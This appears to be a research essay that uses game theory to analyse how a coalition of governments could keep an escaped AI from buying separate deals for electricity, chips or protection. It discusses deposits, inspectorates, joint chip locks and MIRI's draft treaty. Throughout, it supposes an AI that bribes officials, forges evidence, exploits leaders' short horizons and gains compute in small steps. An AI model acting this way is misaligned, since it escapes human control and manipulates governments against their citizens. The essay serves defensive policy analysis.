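A 2010 study by Mary Rigdon and Doug Smith replicated the finding that messages reduce robbery and gave further evidence that some players resist against their own financial interest. *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) describes a related game in which players could steal from one another. Most players put far less effort into theft when they could write to each other freely.

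These results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. In sessions with messages and the same partners for 50 rounds, joint resistance ranged from zero to 89 per cent. The students also had an easier task than governments would, because they knew whom the ruler had robbed and because joint resistance always worked.

They also had only one partner to worry about. In a 1997 draft of *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast show why cooperation is harder in larger groups. In their model, each state can contribute 1 to a common good, and each contribution produces more than 1 in total, shared equally among all the states. If any state fails to contribute, they all stop. When each contribution produces 1.2 and the discount factor is 0.8, six states can keep cooperating but seven cannot. If the discount factor falls to 0.7, only two can.

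### What the members could agree to forbid

The simplest rule would forbid any private contact with the AI. But the AI could put a member in breach of that rule by writing to one of the member's ministers, and it might do so just to make the other members suspicious. It could also write to thousands of officials in one day. The rule would therefore have to cover only members that knowingly replied, which would be harder to prove than contact alone.

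A ban on giving the AI computing power would be easier to check, because chips cross borders and large datacentres use a lot of electricity. But it would not cover a government that helps the AI without supplying any equipment, for example by agreeing not to search for its servers.

The coalition could instead treat any unreported offer as a breach. This rule would cover every kind of deal, and a member that received an offer could comply by telling the others within, say, a day. Britain did much the same in 1917 by telling its allies about Germany's approach. But the member should report its refusal along with the offer. If the others learn only that A has an offer of 101, they may expect A to sign and therefore accept less themselves, which is how the AI's list of unequal offers works.

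If a member hid an offer, the others would have to learn of it from defectors, intercepted messages or unexplained electricity use. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, studies citizens who each see their own imperfect evidence of a ruler's behaviour. They struggle to threaten him together because none of them knows what the others have seen. If each of the other four governments in a five-member coalition had an independent 80 per cent chance of detecting a secret deal, all four would detect it only 41 per cent of the time. A joint inspectorate with the same chance of detecting it could tell all four at once.

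An inspectorate would also make mistakes. If it has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 22 per cent. Fearon finds that when the evidence is unreliable, some needless rebellions have to happen. A coalition that demanded certainty before acting would avoid needless responses, but an AI could then make offers with little risk of a response. The AI might also forge evidence of a deal to make the coalition waste effort or accuse a loyal member.

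De Figueiredo and Weingast point out that states can appoint a central authority to catch those that don't contribute, but the powers it needs to do so also help it encroach on the states. An inspectorate with access to every member's datacentres would raise the same worry. It would also be an obvious target for the AI, since a few inspectors might be cheaper to bribe than a government. Bandeira (2024) identifies a similar weakness in constitutions, whose enforcement may depend on people a leader can bribe or threaten.

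Governments may not agree on a rule in time. Weingast (2005) notes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises. Similarly, governments might take an AI's offers seriously only after one government had accepted.

### A vaccine for electricity

The members might disagree about an exchange that would save lives. If an epidemic broke out in state C, the AI might offer C a vaccine design in return for ten days of electricity for one datacentre. C would break a ban on contact by answering, and a ban on supplying computing power by switching on the datacentre. If the coalition only required members to report offers, C could tell the others and then accept.

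Under any rule, some members would probably want to make an exception, and others would fear what the AI could do with ten days of computing. Each member might hold back because it doubted that the rest would respond, so the AI would have good reason to begin with a case like this. In Weingast's repeated game, letting one robbery pass is enough to end all later resistance, so an exception that some members regard as a breach could do lasting damage.

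The members could reduce that risk by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. They might let C accept information as a gift but require everyone's consent before it gave anything in return. If they approved the exchange, they would negotiate it jointly and all receive the vaccine, so it would no longer be a separate deal. If they refused, they would be asking C to let some of its citizens die for the coalition's sake. C's government might well sign the deal anyway, and its voters would probably forgive it.

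### Why members might still not resist

A favoured member may prefer the divided outcome. In the laboratory game, B gets 9 when the ruler robs only A and 8 when he robs nobody. In Weingast's argument, B resists only because the ruler will rob B too if it gives in. If B instead believes that the ruler will keep paying it, it gives in, because 9 a year is better than 8. An AI would therefore want its favoured members to believe that it will keep paying them.

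Signatories have some reason to doubt the AI's promises. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader whom nobody can hold to account can credibly recruit only limited support, because he will be tempted to cheat his supporters later. He can recruit more if he organises them into a court that could bring him down. An AI might do something similar by giving its signatories joint control of an off-switch. That would make its promises more believable, unless the signatories suspected it had copies elsewhere.

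An AI could also get past the coalition's limit in small steps. Suppose a joint response would leave each member worse off by 15, and each new supply of electricity to the AI leaves each of the others worse off by 5. No single step seems worth a response, but after four steps each of them has lost 20. The coalition could add up all the steps since the beginning, or it could forbid any supply at all, since members will argue less about whether the AI has received anything than about whether it has received too much. But under a total ban the first breach looks trivial, and few governments would shut down a power station over one rack of servers.

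The threat to respond may also be too costly to be believed. In the laboratory, resisting cost 1, or an eighth of what a group has in a year without robbery. If it cost 20 instead, a favoured group that expected the ruler to rob it in every later year should still resist if its discount factor is above about 0.78. But a leader who has an even chance of losing office each year, and cares only about his time in power, has a discount factor of at most 0.5, so he would resist only if it cost 5 or less. A threat that would be believable from a country that thinks decades ahead can therefore fail to be believable when the politician who has to carry it out may soon leave office.

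Threats of smaller responses would be easier to believe. The coalition could start with a single system and leave the power stations until last, as in Gruetzemacher's plan. The coalition would then still have something left to threaten. The ruler in Weingast's model behaves because he keeps a payoff of 6 if he does, but an AI has nothing to lose by making offers if the coalition is already doing everything it can to destroy it.

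## Devices that make separate deals dearer or useless

A threat to respond to a separate deal works only if governments later carry it out, even though doing so hurts them. Members of a coalition could instead act in advance to make the AI pay more for each signature or gain less from it. No coalition has tried this against an AI, but the five-state example can at least show what each device would change, starting from the 280 that an AI needs to win all five states with its list of unequal offers.

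### Deposits that a signatory loses

If each state hands over a deposit, *P*, and loses it by signing a separate deal, the AI has to add *P* to every offer. Signing all five states then costs 280 + 5*P*, so an AI that can pay at most 350 can't afford them all once *P* exceeds 14.

That AI could still buy fewer states. With deposits of 15, four signatures cost 330 and three cost 285. If the AI needs only three, the deposit has to exceed about 37 to put them out of its reach. If it needs only one host, the deposit has to exceed 250, far more than a state's freedom is worth to it. Secrecy also weakens deposits. If the coalition discovers only half of all separate deals, a signatory expects to lose only half its deposit, so the deposit *P* has to exceed 28 to have the same effect as 14 would if every deal were discovered.

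The same deposits protect the coalition much better if forfeited money goes to the states that have not yet signed. The last of these states would then collect four deposits, so it has much less to fear from being last. For a small deposit *P*, the price of winning all five states rises to about 280 + 11.4*P*, so a deposit of just over 6 is enough to stop an AI with 350. The gain is larger still when the AI relies on every state expecting the others to sign. With a deposit of 14, the AI can then win all five for 120 if the states that have not signed get none of the forfeited money, but needs 400 if they share it.

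Somebody outside the coalition has to hold the members' deposits. If each member left a quarter of its deposit with each of the other four, a state that signed a separate deal would lose *P* but could keep the *P* it was holding for them. The AI could make that outsider an offer as well. Assets abroad can serve as a deposit even if their owner never agreed to it. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves, most of it at a clearing house in Belgium, and they have argued ever since about whether they may confiscate it.

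Somebody also has to decide whether a state has signed a separate deal. The other states are poor judges if they share the forfeited deposit, because they would profit from a false conviction. With five states and a deposit of 14, four accusers would gain 3.5 each by convicting an innocent fifth state. Inspectors on fixed pay would not have this motive.

### Paying tempted members to stay

When the AI offers A 110 to sign, A would gain 10 by accepting and the other four would lose 20 each, or 80 in total. If each of the four pays A 3 to refuse, A has 112 and they keep 97 each instead of 80. They could outbid the AI until its offer reached 180.

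Each of the four would rather let the other three pay, so the coalition should fix the contributions beforehand. But a fund that pays any member with an offer gives every member a reason to claim to have one. A state that falsely reports an offer of 110 gains 12, whatever the others do. If all five report one, each receives 12 and pays 12, which leaves each with 100. A state with a real offer of 110 will then accept it.

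Asking for proof of an offer wouldn't help much, because the AI can write offers effortlessly and a member that wanted compensation could request one. The AI might send written offers to all five members, since they would then quarrel over who deserved to be paid.

Even if every member is honest, an AI can defeat compensation by announcing that it will pay 110 to whichever state signs first. All five states then have a real offer, and the coalition would need 550 to make refusing worth 110 to each, but it has only 500. Deposits work better against this offer. If each state would forfeit a deposit of more than 10 by signing, none wants the 110, and the coalition doesn't have to pay anybody.

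### Equal terms for everyone

If the AI had to offer every state the same amount, it would have to pay each of them 100, or 500 in total, to be certain of winning all five. It could pay much less if it was willing to rely on what the states expect of one another. The offers in this table are slightly above what a state would get by refusing.

| Offer to each state | Total cost | How many others a state must expect to sign |
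|---|---|---|
| 101 | 505 | None |
| 81 | 405 | One |
| 61 | 305 | Two |
| 31 | 155 | Three |
| 15 | 75 | All four |

An offer of 15 succeeds if each state is sure that the others will sign, because a state that refused alone would get 10. But if a state thinks that the other four will either all sign or all refuse, it should accept 15 only if it is more than 94 per cent sure they will sign. Equal terms therefore help a coalition whose members trust one another, but do very little for one whose members already fear that the others will sign. In Boone and colleagues' experiment with students, sellers who made both offers at once succeeded about as often with equal terms as without them.

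The coalition can't make rules for the AI, but it could require any member that signs a separate deal to share what it receives equally with the others. If A had to divide 110 in gold among all five states, it would keep only 22 and wouldn't sign for that amount.

A sharing rule would also undermine the deals an AI could easily make by copying its knowledge. In the earlier example, a state that signed alone got a package worth 105, of which 80 came from having weapons that the other four lacked. If it had to share the package, it would lose that military lead and keep only the 25 from the medicine and cheaper energy. A state that refused while another signed would get the same 25 and keep its freedom. Every state would therefore wait for another to sign, and none would. The rule depends on governments handing over what they received, and they would probably share a medicine much more readily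 than a missile design.

### Making members disclose offers

Requiring the AI to disclose its offers can reduce what it has to pay. If states expect one another to refuse, the AI must pay them about 500 in total when its offers are secret, but only 280 when they can all read A's offer. In Segal's theory, the buyer profits from the harm that each deal does to those who refuse, and publishing the offers does not change that harm.

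Disclosing signatures may be more useful than disclosing offers. A public register of signed deals, kept by inspectors, would expose an AI that had no deals but told each of five states that the other four had already signed. But once two states had signed, the register would prove to a third state how weak its position was, so the AI would not have to convince it.

The members could instead report offers in confidence to the inspectors, who would announce only refusals. B would then hear that A had turned the AI down, but wouldn't learn about an offer that A was still considering. But an AI that wants its best offer known can publish it. Even then, the reporting rule would provide a way to catch secret deals, since a government that has signed one must either report the offer or break the rule.

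### Joint control of what the AI wants

A state can sell only what it can deliver. Suppose the AI wants processors, and the five states have arranged that none of their large datacentres will run without permission from all five. A state that signs alone then delivers nothing and harms nobody. Any state can keep its 100 by refusing, whatever the others do, so the AI has to pay 500 in total, and rumours don't lower the price.

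The protection nearly disappears if four permissions are enough. The AI can then win all five states for 55 by making the promise modelled on Dal Bó's bribe, which pays each signatory 1 more than it would have had by refusing.

Giving every member a veto is dangerous if the AI benefits from deadlock, so the members should arrange for a deadlock to turn the machines off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Manufacturers would build locks into new AI chips that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. An AI that made a deal with one government could then get machines switched off but not on.

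That is still a lot of power to give each member. A government could use it in a trade dispute, and an AI that had stolen one government's key could shut down the computers the others were using to look for it. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls secure against capable states would take two to five years to develop, though they hope adding controls to existing chips would take only one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

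Joint control also works only for things that can be switched on or off. Five governments can share control of a datacentre, but not of a great power's decision to leave the AI alone.

### More members than the coalition needs

A coalition can be cheaper to defend if it has more members than it needs. Suppose any three of the five states can stop the AI and, unlike in the main example, none of them cares which side wins. An outside great power pays them to stay in the coalition. The AI then makes the final offers, with 60 to spend on winning them over.

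| States the great power pays | States the AI must win over | Payment needed for each state | Total cost to the great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 100 |

With exactly three states, the AI could spend its whole 60 on any one of them, so the great power has to offer 60 to each. With five, the AI has to split its 60 among three states, so the great power can keep all five by offering each 20. Promising to pay only the states whose departure is decisive wouldn't help the AI here, because a state that leaves loses its 20 whether or not its departure is decisive.

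The reasoning comes from *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996), which studies two rivals who buy votes in a legislature one after the other. It finds that when the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition, a bare majority is generally not the cheapest coalition to buy. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) works out exactly when a buyer should pay for a bare majority and when for everyone, and shows that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and restored their result by assuming that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of its coalition.

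People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Buying supermajorities in the lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2021), participants played the lobbies and bought more votes than they needed. According to the paper's 2019 version, the model predicted behaviour less well when both sides moved at the same time. A coalition and an AI that were both improvising offers over the same few days would be closer to the simultaneous case.

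Spare members help only if the AI needs to win over several states rather than one willing host. Each additional member also learns the coalition's plans and might sell them to the AI. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent with five members and 92 per cent with fifty.

### Pledges that take effect together

Some governments that ought to refuse the AI's offers together will never sign a treaty with each other. Intermediaries might connect them through chains of contracts like those Watson describes. In his example, two firms collaborate on a project, and each relies on its own supplier. Neither supplier can make a contract with the other supplier or with the other's firm. If everyone cooperates, each supplier gets 5. A supplier that quietly pursued its own interests while the rest carried on would get 9, but it would get only 4 if everyone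 abandoned the project.

Watson's contracts ensure that such a supplier gets 4. They are tentative at first, and each firm guarantees to the other that its supplier will do its part. Suppose the first supplier refuses to sign. Its firm would owe the other firm 4 under the guarantee, so it cancels its agreement with the other firm while cancelling is still free. The second firm then pays 6 to cancel with the second supplier, because keeping that contract would cost it 7. The second supplier sees this and gives up on the project too. The first supplier can foresee all this, so it signs.

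The five states could borrow two features of this arrangement. Their pledge to refuse the AI could take effect only once all five had signed, so a government that doubted the others would risk nothing by signing first. A great power could also vouch for a smaller ally, as each firm vouches for its supplier. If it had to pay the other members 15 whenever the ally signed with the AI, it would be willing to spend up to 15 to keep the ally loyal.

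If a pledge takes effect only once all five governments sign, an AI could hold it up by paying one of them to delay signing. A delay breaks no promise and may not look suspicious, so the bribe could be small. If four signatures were enough, the AI would have to pay two governments to delay.

The chain of cancellations is harder to apply to states. It deters Watson's supplier because the supplier loses when the others stop cooperating. A state that has signed with the AI gets only what the AI pays it, so it loses nothing when the rest of the coalition falls apart, and the AI gains. The states should therefore write their pledge so that the remaining members stay bound after one leaves, and the one that leaves pays a penalty. Written promises without much of a penalty did little to hold wartime allies that had already decided to leave. A penalty large enough to matter is effectively a deposit,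 which someone has to hold.

Watson also assumes an outside enforcer and actions that everybody can verify. His example of a manager and two workers shows what can go wrong when actions can't be verified. A court can see whether the team produced its full output, but not who is to blame if it didn't. Each worker's pay has to depend on full output, so the manager can secretly decline to hire one of them and save more on the other's pay than the lost work was worth. As a result, neither worker makes an effort. If inspectors could tell only that some member had helped the AI, a state could similarly help it and then demand compensation from the others.

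Even for the case where everyone can verify everything, Watson proves only that a good outcome is possible. His contracts also allow outcomes in which people refuse because they expect the others to refuse.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would catch

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a detailed plan for a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, to stop people from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do so safely. Several of its rules would also make it harder for an existing AI to make deals, though Scher and colleagues did not design it for that purpose.

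Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into declared facilities. They would update their lists at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements would show how owners used the chips. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A government that gave an AI a large datacentre would therefore have to hide a lot, and many people could reveal it.

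The draft's limits fit an escaped AI less well, because most concern training. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, but an AI that has escaped is already trained and mainly needs chips to run on. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They write that if a model able to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. An AI might also spread itself over many small clusters that inspectors don't monitor. The draft forbids owners to network such clusters into a larger one, but an owner might not know that an AI had done so.

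A great power could promise not to act against the AI in exchange for some benefit, without breaking the draft agreement. Members may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence, but they don't have to. They also don't have to look for dangerous activity in countries outside the agreement. They promise only not to impede reasonable measures by others.

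Under the agreement's voting rules, surprise inspections of suspected sites need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so an AI that won over either government could block them all. But a member can take Protective Actions without asking the Council first, and the United States and China would each check compliance for themselves, with access to all the information that the agreement's technical body collects. To be safe from attack, the AI would need deals with both, and perhaps with other members too.

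States outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could hardly make their own, because TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines required. An outsider would therefore have fewer chips to sell to an AI, but it would also have more to gain from a deal with one, just as Tlaxcala had more to gain from a deal with Cortés after sixty years without salt and cotton. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will persuade outsiders to join. Their draft lets outsiders rent monitored chips over the internet, which might reduce their resentment, although Scher and colleagues say members could forbid that too.

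A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This resembles losing a deposit, but the clusters are on the leaver's own soil, so someone would have to seize them if it refused. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or datacentres in third countries that could seize them. These would put the deposit under someone else's control. A state that signed with an AI in secret wouldn't give notice, and a desperate one might accept the loss. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite years of sanctions.

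Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their plan. Because its timetable is measured in months, the plan would also have to be in force before an AI escaped.

### The members with least to lose

When some members would lose little if a coalition broke up, the coalition can penalise them for making separate deals or offer them benefits that make such deals less tempting. Among their precedents, Scher and colleagues cite a centre that opened in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so that they would be less tempted to help other countries build bombs.

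In the coalition where four states keep 115 each and leave the fifth with 40, the AI can sign the fifth state for 40 and then the others for 80, 60, 30 and 10, assuming that the four share equally once the fifth has gone. The total is 220, which is 60 less than the AI would pay if all five had shared equally from the start. The coalition could bring the total back to 280 by taking a deposit of 12 from each member, or by giving the fifth state 60 more, with 15 coming from each of the other four.

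Deposits are harder to obtain and enforce than fair shares, although they look cheaper because a state loses its deposit only if it signs a separate deal with the AI. A state that gets 40 from a coalition has little reason to hand over a deposit. If it does sign, the coalition has to collect from a state that the AI may by then be protecting. With a fair share, the coalition has nothing to collect, because the other members pay the state year by year and can stop on the day it signs.

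The difference is largest for the first state the AI approaches. With deposits of 14, the AI can win over the badly treated state for 54, but it would have to pay 114 for a state with a fair share of 100. To raise the badly treated state's price to 114 with a penalty alone, the coalition would need a penalty of 74, nearly twice what that state gets from membership.

Even if members get equal shares of 100, the AI can offer 110 to whoever signs first, so the coalition still needs deposits of more than 10. Members could also exaggerate their hardships to get a larger share, just as they could invent offers from the AI. The coalition can avoid most of this exaggeration by paying for losses that anyone can see, such as a closed power station.

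A share in decisions may matter to members as much as money. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by itself and need not adopt other members' proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers keeps the agreement flexible. It also gives an AI fewer veto-holders to win over. But most governments would have to give up powerful AI under rules that the Council's two rival members can rewrite, and an AI could easily promise those governments more respect.

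Fairness between countries may not be enough for a leader whose own position is at risk. The president in the earlier example expects 50 if he refuses the AI and about 52 if he signs, because the AI would help him stay in office. An extra 4 for his country would make him refuse. So would a penalty of 2.5 on his country for signing. The penalty can be smaller because he would probably still be in office to feel it. He would have to believe that the coalition would find out if he signed.
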